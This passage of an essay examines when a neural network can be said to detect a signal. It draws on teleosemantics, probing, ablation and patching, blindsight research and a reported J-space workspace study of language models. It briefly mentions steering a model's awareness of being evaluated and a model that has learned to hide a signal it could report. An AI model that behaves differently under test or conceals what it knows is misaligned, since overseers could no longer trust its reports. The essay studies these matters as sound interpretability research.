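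This account allows for error, which an account based on information alone does not. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that carrying information is factive for Dretske, meaning that a state can carry the information that the room is warm only if the room is warm. But a state with a function can perform it badly. A thermostat next to a lamp registers a warm room when the room is cold, and this counts as an error because the strip's function is to register the room's temperature.

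Trained networks fit Dretske's account unusually well. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the output, so a later layer comes to depend on an earlier activation because that activation helps produce the right answer. The view also correctly implies that the sheet of paper with a wrong sum on it detects nothing, because nothing happens on the paper as a result of the error. And it fits the way people usually use talk of detection, which is to explain behaviour. "She braked because she detected the ice" would explain nothing if her braking did not depend on whatever in her carried information about the ice.

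### What the frog's "bug detector" detects

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin and colleagues recorded from fibres in a frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of its eye. One group of fibres, which people have since called bug detectors, responded strongly to a small, dark moving object. These fibres did not respond when the researchers moved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, but they did respond when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph.

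Frogs will also snap at small pellets, and philosophers disagree about whether the fibres are then in error. In a pond, nearly every small dark moving thing is a bug and nearly every bug is food, so the response carries information about all three. Ruth Millikan argues that what a state means depends on its consumer, which is whatever acts on it. The state means what has to be true for that action to succeed in the way that explains why the mechanism survived. Snapping helps a frog only when it catches food, so on her view the state means food and the pellet is a false alarm. Karen Neander replies that the fibres' own job is to respond to small dark moving things, so they did their job when they responded to the pellet, and the frog was unlucky. Jerry Fodor argues against both that natural selection can't favour one description over the other if the two always coincided in the frog's past.

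Millikan's approach also separates detection from reliability. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. The slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving is useful only when there is danger. A state may therefore carry little information about a condition and still have the function of indicating it.

The same dispute arises over the sea passages. If the model says "yes" to a passage about rowing on a lake, the answer may be a false alarm about the sea or a correct response to boating vocabulary, depending on what the state is for. The use view doesn't settle such cases automatically, but it makes the network's use of the state the relevant evidence. By that standard, the 1959 recordings alone could not show that the fibres detect anything. They showed what the fibres encode, and calling the fibres "bug detectors" assumes that the frog's snapping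 depends on them.

### Harding's criteria and Yetman's objection

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas of this kind into tests for language models. She proposes that activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria for different theories to adapt. In later research on the internal mechanisms of networks, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes its account of representation from her.

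One of Harding's examples is a version of BERT trained to judge grammar, which wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can test whether the model uses parts of speech at all by removing the information that a part-of-speech probe uses and checking whether the model's judgements get worse. The researcher can then test this explanation by altering the activation so that the probe classifies "waltzes" as a noun and checking whether BERT now accepts the sentence.

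Yetman accepts something close to the first two criteria but rejects the third. Harding includes it on the grounds that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that the same representation can lead to either. A traveller who reads an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will still do well on the highways.

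These cases show that errors in a representation don't explain failure on their own. They are weaker objections to the criterion itself, which only requires that error be possible, and either map could be wrong about a street. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the criterion as redundant, though only for identifying beliefs. Dropping the criterion matters little when an evaluator already knows what a state is for. Without that knowledge, the evaluator can't tell a false alarm from a correct response to something else.

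Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. Having a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city, so Yetman asks whether the information supports robust behaviour related to the feature in general. Suppose the sea-word model doesn't use the surplus when it answers yes or no, but does use it when it suggests a title for the passage. Harding's approach describes this model more exactly because it considers each task separately. Yetman's is more useful for finding out what information the model has available.

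### What ablation, patching and steering show

Ablation removes part of an activation. If ŵ is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the experimenter replaces the activation z with

z − (z·ŵ)ŵ

which sets the component along ŵ to zero and leaves everything else alone. If the answers get worse, and get worse by more than they do when the experimenter removes a random direction, then the model needed that component for those answers.

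Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter saves an activation from that run and inserts it at the same place while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the inserted activation was sufficient to change the answer, given everything else in the Colosseum run. One can also patch along a single direction v of length 1:

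patched B = B + (p_A − p_B)v

Here A and B are the two activations, and p_A and p_B measure how far each extends along v.

Steering adds a direction to a network's activations at a strength the experimenter chooses. If the output changes as intended, later layers can use that direction, but this doesn't show that they use it on any ordinary input. Similarly, a smoke alarm's test button can show that the siren works without showing that the sensor has registered smoke. The same caution applies to experiments that steer a model's evaluation awareness, which is its ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

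For the sea passages, the most informative intervention would be to take a passage with the surplus and replace only its component along the sea-word direction with the value from a matched plain passage. If the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits then moves to about its value for plain passages, the model was using that component on that passage. Steering the model on a plain passage until it says "yes" would establish much less.

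The activation must also have its effect because it carries the signal. As Yetman notes, someone could use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk without using any information about the city. Similarly, an ablation that makes a model write gibberish shows that the activation mattered for something, but not that it mattered because it carried the signal.

### How these interventions can mislead

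Ablating a component may barely change a model's output even if the model had been relying on it, because other components can compensate. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that some later components of a language model are normally inactive but take over when an experimenter removes an earlier one. A researcher who suspects this can remove the backup components as well, or measure the effect on the next few layers before they compensate.

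Makelov and colleagues show algebraically that patching can produce the opposite error. Suppose an activation has two perpendicular directions. The first, which they call disconnected, differs between inputs A and B but does not affect any later layer. The second, which they call dormant, has the same value for both inputs but would change the output if it varied. With the disconnected value first, the activations are A = (4, 0) and B = (0, 0).

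Let v point halfway between the two directions, so that v = (1, 1)/√2. Then p_A is 4/√2 and p_B is 0, and patching along v turns B into (2, 2). This raises the dormant value from 0 to 2, a value it doesn't have on either input. The patch therefore changes the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, but the result looks as if the experimenter had found the variable that the model does use.

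Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in a language model whose task was to identify which of two people in a sentence received something. They patched one direction inside an MLP layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. This seemed to switch information about the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also used the algebra to explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights that don't seem to store it.

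Alternatively, the model may represent the variable along both directions, with effects that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that such pairs of directions exist in a great many layers. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it includes explanations most researchers would accept. They also argued that the practical examples resulted from the training and evaluation methods used in the experiments.

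Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, an evaluator should be suspicious when patching one direction changes the output but patching the entire component does not. In the numerical example, patching the whole activation turns B into (4, 0), which has no effect on the output because the dormant value is still 0. Makelov and colleagues also found a case that passed further tests, and they argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

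Steering can also push activations outside their normal range. If real passages have values between 1 and 4 along the sea-word direction and an experimenter adds 20, later layers receive activations that no passage would produce, and we may learn little about ordinary processing from their response. Ablation has a milder version of this problem when it sets a component to zero that is never close to zero on real inputs. Experimenters can instead replace the component with its average value, keep steering within the range they observe, and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

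### Information that a network encodes but may not use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy gave an early demonstration that networks encode information their task doesn't require. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One set trained on about 70,000 pairs in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. Comparison networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

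A probe could read tense about equally well from networks given the past-tense training and networks given the ordinary training. For one design, its accuracy was 82.8% and 82.9% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When similar networks started with random vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% but was still nearly the same for both kinds of training.

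They then built an artificial task in which a network had to classify pairs of strings by whether they began with the same letter. The letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings and had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well while encoding less about the "c". This makes sense if a network with spare capacity doesn't need to discard irrelevant features of its input.

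These experiments show only that a network can encode tense when its task does not require it. The network might still use tense in a way that does not help with the task, and the experiments did not include interventions on its activations to test this.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, intervened on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising two internal states. Linear probes could read many facts about a puzzle from these states. The probes identified whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule with about 88% accuracy, and whether the model had drawn a valid path through a maze with 92% to 96% accuracy. But removing the directions the probes used from the states changed the model's performance very little, about as much as removing random directions did.

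Removing the slowly updated state lowered Sudoku accuracy by 19 percentage points, so the state as a whole mattered. In the mazes, probes could decode information about the path almost equally well from both states, but the two states had quite different causal roles. Replacing the frequently updated state with one from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fifth step onwards. Replacing the slowly updated state had little effect until the final step.

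Rodrigues and Kang infer that the network spreads its computation across many directions. This is plausible, and the failed ablations don't rule out that the network uses information about broken rules. Each state has 512 dimensions, and after the experimenter removes one direction, a new probe may recover the same information from the others. Some researchers therefore train a probe, remove its direction, train another on what remains, and continue until no probe succeeds. They also need to compare the result with removing the same number of random directions, because removing enough directions will damage the network's performance whatever those directions encode.

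Rodrigues and Kang also tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features from a large learned dictionary. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. They take the similar drops as further evidence of distributed computation, but errors in rewriting the activation may have caused most of the damage in both cases.

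The direction a probe finds may also depend on how researchers trained the probe. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared two probes on the same layers of a language model that had given wrong answers to mathematics problems. In some attempts, one step had ruined any chance of success, while in others the model could still have recovered. One probe scored a ruined attempt higher than a recoverable one with probability 0.76, and the other with probability 0.40. Researchers can read both orderings from the activations, so neither probe can show which ordering, if either, the model relies on.

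### Vectors that steer a model where decoders fail

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) reports what looks like the reverse case, in which an intervention works although decoding fails. The study used function vectors, which capture the effect of showing a model examples of a task. To make one for naming capital cities, Nadaf averaged the model's activations over prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a new prompt can make it name the capital without any examples.

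Nadaf tested steering on 12 tasks in each of 6 models, for 72 combinations. In each combination, he also looked for the correct answer in the activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest. He expected to find cases where the answer could be decoded but steering failed, but found only 3. In 10 combinations, steering worked and the logit lens failed. A nonlinear probe found the answer in 5 of those 10, and every decoder failed in the other 5.

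Those five cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Three involve naming an object's colour, where the nonlinear probe scored over 80%. Nadaf counted these as failures because a control probe trained on shuffled labels did at least as well. There are so few colours that a probe can score highly by learning which are common. He was right to use the control to avoid falsely claiming that the answer is encoded, but it doesn't show that the answer is absent.

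The fourth case is naming a word's first letter. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the correct letter appeared anywhere in the model's first few tokens, which could happen by chance because a single letter occurs in many words. After steering, the correct letter was among the logit lens's top ten tokens in at most 3.5% of cases at any layer. If that includes the last layer, where the lens shows the model's actual output, the model was rarely close to giving the letter as its next token. The fifth case, naming synonyms, has neither problem.

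More importantly, Nadaf used the decoders to look for a different signal from the one he added by steering. He searched for the answer in activations from ordinary prompts, before adding the vector. He interprets the vector as something like an instruction to perform the task, because translating it directly into tokens gives mostly irrelevant fragments. Once he had added it, a simple decoder could presumably have shown that it was present. In one of the three colour cases, steering even raised the logit lens's accuracy at finding the answer from 1% to 92%.

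Nadaf's results show that standard decoders can miss what a model is able to compute, but they do not show a model using a signal that it doesn't encode. Because the results rely on steering, they show what the model can do with a vector supplied by the experimenter.

### A signal that never changes the answer

The hardest case for the use view is a signal that alters later layers, or even the logits, but never the answer. For example, the irrelevant floor area in the physics problems of Mishra and colleagues lowered the model's confidence in its answer without changing the answer.

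If any effect on later processing counted as use, this view would differ very little from the permissive one. Every later layer of a transformer takes the residual stream as input, so almost any encoded signal will have some effect. Yetman cites a similar complaint by the philosopher William Ramsey, who argues that the notion of representation becomes vacuous if it covers everything with a causal role in processing.

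Defenders of this view could instead count only changes in the answer. Detection would then depend on the software that picks the tokens. The same small rise in the probability of "yes" would count if the software samples tokens but not if it always picks the most probable one, even though the network has done the same computation. Defenders can accept this by treating the network and the software as one system, much as a frog needs muscles to snap, but it is an odd result for anyone who wants to know what the network detects.

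A better answer comes from how language models are trained. Pretraining scores a model on the probability it gives to the token that comes next, so it rewards better probabilities whether or not the top token changes. Harding's framework can accommodate this by treating the probabilities as the system's output and the training loss as the measure of success. If training strengthened a connection from sea words to the logits because this improved the model's predictions, the connection is a good example of recruitment in Dretske's sense. But the floor area has no bearing on the kinetic energy, so its effect is more likely to be a by-product of how the model handles extra numbers.

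Defenders can also say that a network may use a signal even when other evidence outweighs it. To test this, an experimenter could reword the question until the model was almost equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", and then remove the signal by patching. If the answer changed, the signal would have been influencing the model under the original wording too, but not enough to change its answer, unless the new wording had also changed how the model processed the passage.

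If the signal reaches a few later layers but never the logits, defenders of the use view should say that the network encodes the signal but does not detect it. Part of the network may detect it in the limited sense that one layer responds to what another has computed, but the signal has no effect on what the network does. This verdict is provisional, because the signal may still affect later answers.

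## The view that the signal must be available for report

On the third view, a neural network as a whole detects a signal only if the signal is available to it for answering questions, reasoning and acting flexibly. A response in one part of the network is not enough. For comparison, when a doctor shines a light into an unconscious patient's eyes, the pupils may shrink. This counts as detection on the use view, because the reflex exists for what it does in bright light. Most people would say that the patient's eyes or brainstem responded but the patient detected nothing, and on the third view they are right.

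The argument is that an evaluator who asks "Has the model detected the surplus of sea words?" is asking about the whole model, and a part can detect something that the whole misses. Suppose a clerk at a company notices that a supplier's invoices are wrong and corrects for the error in a private spreadsheet. The clerk has detected the error, but the company keeps paying, and its managers would tell an auditor in good faith that the invoices are fine. The company detects the error when the information reaches people who can answer the auditor or stop the payments.

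Another argument for this view is that detection explains more behaviour than a reflex does. If the driver braked because she detected ice, we also expect her to warn her passengers, slow down at the next bend and perhaps take another road home. A reflex would explain only the braking. Similarly, if the words about the sea in a passage only make "harbour" more likely as the next word, the model has something like a reflex to them. If it can also answer questions about them, or leave them out of a summary on request, then saying that it detected them explains much more of what it does.

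The report can be nonverbal, as when a monkey reports a direction of motion by looking left or right. The signal only has to be available for report, whether or not a report is made, so a model that could report the signal but has learned to hide it has still detected it.

### Seeing without saying so

Experiments on human perception show that people can use a signal that they do not report perceiving. In 1984 Cheesman and Merikle flashed colour words such as "blue" and followed each with a mask, a pattern that cuts short the processing of the word. They then measured how the word affected people's responses to a patch of colour. They distinguished two thresholds. At the objective threshold, people who have to choose which word appeared do no better than chance. At the subjective threshold, they believe they are only guessing but are right more often than chance. The words still affected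 responses to the patches at the subjective threshold, but not at the objective one.

Undetected words therefore had an effect if the threshold for detection is set by what people say about their own guessing, but not if it is set by forced choice. Cheesman and Merikle defended the subjective threshold with a further result in 1986. When most of the words matched the colour that followed, participants took advantage of this only at exposures above the subjective threshold, though the words still had an effect below it. This is close to what the report view predicts.

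Other experiments found effects where even forced choice was near chance. In 1998 Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues asked people to decide whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. Just before it, they showed a masked number for 43 milliseconds. Responses were faster when the masked number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one, and recordings of brain activity showed that the masked number had begun to prepare a hand to respond. Participants didn't report seeing the masked numbers and performed close to chance when the experimenters tested them directly. (A short test can't distinguish a d′ of 0 from a small one, so "close to chance" leaves some room for doubt.)

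The best-known case is blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves people apparently blind in part of their visual field. In 1974 Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, DB, who could point to lights in that region far more accurately than chance while insisting that he saw nothing there. On the use view, DB detected the lights. Defenders of the report view can reply that such patients make little use of the information unless an experimenter presses them to guess. The philosopher Ned Block noted in a 1995 article that a thirsty patient will not spontaneously reach for a glass of water in the blind region.

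### Blindness or a strict criterion

Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is degraded conscious vision combined with a strict criterion. On his account, what these patients still see is faint and unlike their earlier vision, so they answer "no" when asked whether they saw anything but do well in forced choice. The invented model in the worked example showed the same pattern, and nobody would explain that by supposing it had two kinds of perception.

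In 2008, Overgaard and colleagues described a patient who fits this account. The patient appeared to have blindsight when allowed to answer only "yes" or "no". But when using a four-step scale of clarity, the patient reported faint impressions and was more accurate when the impressions were clearer.

Peters and Lau (2015) looked for perception without awareness in people without brain damage, using a method that avoids the criterion. Each trial had two masked intervals, only one of which contained a tilted pattern. Participants judged the tilt in both intervals and then bet on the judgement they were more confident in. If people could perceive the tilt without awareness, their judgements would be better than chance but their bets would not. Peters and Lau instead found that as soon as people could judge the tilt at all, they could also tell which of their judgements to trust.

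That result doesn't necessarily apply to people with brain damage. In 1997 Azzopardi and Cowey tested a well-known blindsight patient, GY, with both yes-or-no questions and forced choice. The two methods gave about the same d′ for ordinary observers near threshold, but GY's d′ was higher in forced choice. A strict criterion alone can't explain this difference, because moving the criterion doesn't change d′. A criterion that varied from trial to trial could explain it, and so could evidence curves of unequal width.

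Michel and Lau replied to Phillips in 2021 that the visual system may apply its own criterion, separate from any used in deciding what to say. This criterion would settle whether the person has any visual impression, and a strict one would be why the patient isn't aware of the light. They also stressed that blindsight doesn't require awareness to be entirely absent, only much poorer than the patient's ability to discriminate would suggest.

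The evidence that best fits the report view comes from an exclusion task. In 2008 Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the location where a target had *not* appeared. He could do this in his sighted field, but in his blind field he tended to name the target's actual location. The information influenced his answer, but he couldn't use it to override the response it normally produces.

The report view can leave open whether such patients have conscious vision. A patient who points correctly can use some information for one kind of answer, but he can't use it to exclude a location and doesn't act on it unprompted. Availability is therefore a matter of degree, and the range of tasks in which the system can use the signal measures it better than the answer to a single question does.

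### Access and felt experience

In the same 1995 article, Block distinguished two meanings of "conscious". A state is access conscious if it is available for reasoning and for the direct control of action, including speech. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone tastes salt. Block worried that researchers who rely on reports measure access consciousness while claiming to explain phenomenal consciousness, since a person might have an experience too briefly to remember and report it.

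On the report view, detection requires only access, which can be defined by what a system does with information. The tests in this section therefore provide evidence about felt experience only when combined with a theory that connects it to access. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), argue that access is all there is to consciousness. They helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that the brain's specialised processes work largely in isolation, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), remain highly uncertain about felt experience in language models even if the models have such a workspace, because it might also require, for example, a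 living body.

Both pieces respond to a study that Anthropic published in July 2026. The study is the most direct test so far of whether only some of the information a language model uses is available for report.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that enable a model to say something, whether or not it does. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and took no position on felt experience.

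Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with the residual stream at some layer and position. If one changes this vector very slightly, the change passes through the later layers and shifts the final vectors at that position and at later ones. For very small changes, the shift is proportional to the change, and a grid of numbers called a Jacobian matrix gives the proportions. The researchers computed these matrices on 1,000 prompts resembling the model's pretraining text and averaged them:

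J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and the average covers all prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Using the logit lens means skipping the multiplication and so assuming that earlier layers already use the final layer's format.

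The averaging matters because an activation may push the model towards a word for reasons specific to one prompt. If a direction raises the score of "ocean" across many unrelated texts, immediately or some words later, it more plausibly makes the ocean available for the model to talk about.

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so one could build any activation by combining enough of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that combine only a few token directions, usually at most 25, in positive amounts. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such vector, and the remainder is everything else. They chose 25 by adding directions until another one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. With 25 directions, the J-space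 part accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few they show the next token. In between, they often include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle layers includes "spider".

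The lens can also write. To exchange one word for another, the researchers measure how much of each word's direction the activation contains, switch the two amounts and leave the rest alone. In symbols,

patched h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V holds the two directions, c holds the two amounts and σ switches them.

### What changes when the J-space changes

In the simplest report experiment, the model has to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranks high in the readout just before the model answers "Soccer". If the researchers swap in the direction for "Rugby", it says "Rugby". This result alone proves little, because the lens selects directions by their tendency to make the model produce certain words, so adding more of the "Rugby" direction should make "Rugby" more likely.

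A better test is whether other directions that encode the same concept work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activation just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each resulting concept vector into a part inside J-space, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. Then they repeated the swaps with each part, after scaling both to the same size.

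| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space, since the remainder had no effect when the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values. They found much the same division when they planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model what it noticed.

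These figures matter for the permissive view because a probe can read any part of a concept vector, including the roughly 93% that has almost no influence on what the model reports. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence that the model could report the concept, even when the probe passes every control.

In the spider prompt, swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, so the swap does more than push the model to say the added word. Across 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such swaps made the appropriate new answer Sonnet 4.5's top-ranked output in 70% of trials. The researchers also found directions for the intermediate steps without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same thing in different ways. They then split these directions into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer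 in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, but in only 6% when they held the J-space part fixed.

Access should also mean that many processes can use the same information. The researchers tested this by making the same swap, such as France for China, while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer that matched the swap ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Country swaps worked most reliably, and number swaps worked poorly. This is good evidence that different processes sometimes share a representation, but the J-space clearly doesn't determine every answer.

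### Saying "French" and writing Spanish

Two of the findings separate the use view from the report view. In the first, the model read a Spanish passage that never mentioned its language. The researchers then gave it various tasks and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space across the tokens of the question.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
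| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it includes a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first three kinds of response followed the swap on nearly every trial, while the last two hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence didn't show whether the model relied on it.

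The swap did not change the passage, which partly explains the result. The model can continue in Spanish by drawing directly on the Spanish words in the passage. But those words were also there when it named the language, and it still produced "French". The two tasks must depend on different internal sources for the same fact.

For the second finding, the researchers kept the passage the same and changed the question before it. One passage led up to an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout anywhere in the passage. When they asked which part of speech would come next, the model answered "adjective", and adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions. They got a similar result with the past tense. In every case the predicted word fitted the grammar, so the model was using the property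 whether or not its name entered the J-space.

A related experiment supports the same point with an intervention. Language models track the length of a line so they can break it in the right place. When the model only continued a text with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the readout, and a swap designed to turn any count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't move the break. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46" without the swap and "65" with it. When the model was asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". Across eleven passages, the swap reliably changed the answers but not the line breaks.

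On the use view, the model detected the language, the part of speech and the line length in these tasks, because each guided what it wrote. Whether the information also entered the J-space is a question about the route it took. After the Spanish swap, it is natural to say that the model detects Spanish but misreports the language.

Defenders of the report view will say that the model as a whole misidentified the language, while the processes that produce fluent text still responded correctly to Spanish. They can point out that the mistake also affects the model's answers about the author and the currency, and presumably anything else it would work out from the language. The report is therefore a good guide to how the model reasons about the passage, but a poor guide to which language it will write next.

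The part of speech is harder for the report view, because "available" is ambiguous. If it means the model could answer when asked, then the model detected the adjective under both questions. If it means the information is already in a form that report and reasoning can use, then the model detected it only when the question called for it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in people and in 2006 introduced a third category, the preconscious, for information that is strong enough to enter the workspace but stays out because attention is elsewhere. The first meaning fits ordinary speech better, since we say somebody can hear the traffic outside even if she notices it only when a visitor mentions it. But it makes the report view more permissive than it first appears, and it needs a limit on how much the question may help, because a question that makes the model re-examine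 the passage may create a detection that wasn't there before.

Some evidence suggests that the J-space matters for control as well as speech. Dehaene and Naccache suggested that Anthropic try an exclusion task like the one GY failed, and they describe the result. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. When the researchers removed the implied concept from the earlier workspace layers, the model could still name the implied country about as well as before, but when it had to name a different one, it wrongly named the implied country about five times as often. GY could likewise respond to stimuli in his blind field but had trouble withholding the response.

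### How much weight the J-space can bear

The most obvious objection is that the lens selects directions by their effects on output, so we should expect those directions to influence output more than others do. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues extend this to the finding that unusually many parts of the network read from the J-space, since a method that looks for large downstream effects will tend to find widely read directions. They don't think this makes the results trivial, and the experiments with separately derived directions are a fair answer to the simplest form of the objection. The definition doesn't guarantee that the part of "spider" that helps the model say "spider" is also the part that leads it to answer that a spider has 8 legs.

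Butlin and colleagues also distinguish a set of accessible representations from a single stream. If arithmetic and storytelling each had accessible representations that reached speech by separate mechanisms, the model would have a set but no stream. They think the study strongly supports a set, and they find the evidence for a stream suggestive but inconclusive. The distinction matters because the report view says that the *whole system* detects the signal. If the model had only a set, "available to the whole system" would only stand for a list of separate abilities.

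The lens is also limited by having only one direction per token, since many concepts take several tokens to name. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. Other concepts may have no convenient name. When swaps of numbers fail, the model may be handling numbers outside any workspace, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell which. The lens may also average over too much. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the method, treats most pairs of positions in the average as noise and proposes keeping only those with the largest effects.

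Absence from the J-space is therefore much weaker evidence than presence in it. The missing "adjective" label is more convincing than most absences, because the label appeared under the same lens in the same passage once the question changed. But this shows only that the label was missing, and the model might still have had the property available in some form that no single word captures.

Finally, Anthropic carried out the study on its own models, whose weights nobody outside the company can inspect. It released code for the method along with its summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), and others have used the lens on open models. The most substantial attempt is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They worked from an advance draft and tested Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.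 Nanda reports in the third invited commentary that swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and that instructions to hold something in mind were moderately successful at changing the readout.

Their results on reasoning were mixed. Swapping the unstated intermediate step changed answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Swapping "France" may therefore have worked only because the directions for "France" and "Paris" are related. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy to make the model reason in two steps. The experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed, and he thinks errors in the replication or the weaker model could explain this. He still finds the evidence for a shared working memory in Anthropic's models compelling, and regards the lens as a rough approximation to it.

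*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a smaller part of the work on Gemma 3 4B. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the lens ranked "spiders" first, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar. The author didn't try any swaps on that model. The article describes Anthropic's experiment with the Spanish passage but doesn't repeat it, and Nanda's list of replicated experiments includes neither that one nor the paired questions. So neither source provides independent evidence for the two findings that matter most to the report view.

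## Whether a silent model has weak evidence, a strict criterion or a misread signal

After Anthropic's researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", their model wrote one language and named another. A more common problem is a silent model, which encodes a signal but gives the same answer whether or not the signal is present. One such model answered "no" to all 200 passages about the sea. The three main explanations are weak evidence, a strict criterion and a misread signal.

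A silent model may have weak evidence, so that its activations hardly separate passages with the signal from passages without it, and no readout could reliably tell them apart. It may have a strict criterion, so that it almost never answers "yes" even when good evidence feeds into the answer. Or it may misread the signal, so that its activations separate the passages well but later layers weight them in a way that loses or even reverses the difference.

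A model that nearly always answers "no" has a strict criterion under all three explanations, so a high c doesn't show that the strict criterion causes the silence. The criterion is the cause only if a more lenient one would help.

| Explanation | d′ of a probe | d′ of the answers | Effect of a more lenient criterion | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | Low | Low | Hits and false alarms rise almost equally | Slightly above chance |
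| Strict criterion | High | High | Hits rise much more than false alarms | Well above chance |
| Misread signal | High | Near zero or negative | False alarms rise as much as hits, or more | At or below chance |

An evaluator can calculate the d′ of the answers from the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits, even if every answer is "no". The explanations can also combine, as in the worked example, where the invented model had a strict criterion and its answers used only part of the evidence. A low probe score only tentatively suggests that the evidence is weak, because a better decoder might find more evidence.

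### How a readout can miss a signal

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, show how a model can misread a signal that a simple probe finds easily. They studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. By "readout" they mean only the last step, which multiplies the final activation h by a vector of weights w for each token to get that token's logit. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model's preference for "are" over "is" is therefore

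margin = h · (w_are − w_is)

Suppose, to simplify, that h has only two numbers. It is (1, 2) after a plural subject and (−1, 2) after a singular one, so a probe on the first number is always right. The model's preference depends on the difference between its two weight vectors.

| w_are − w_is | Margin, plural | Margin, singular | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | Correct both times |
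| (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 1.5 | "are" both times, with the right order |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | "are" both times, with no difference |
| (−0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 | "are" both times, with the wrong order |

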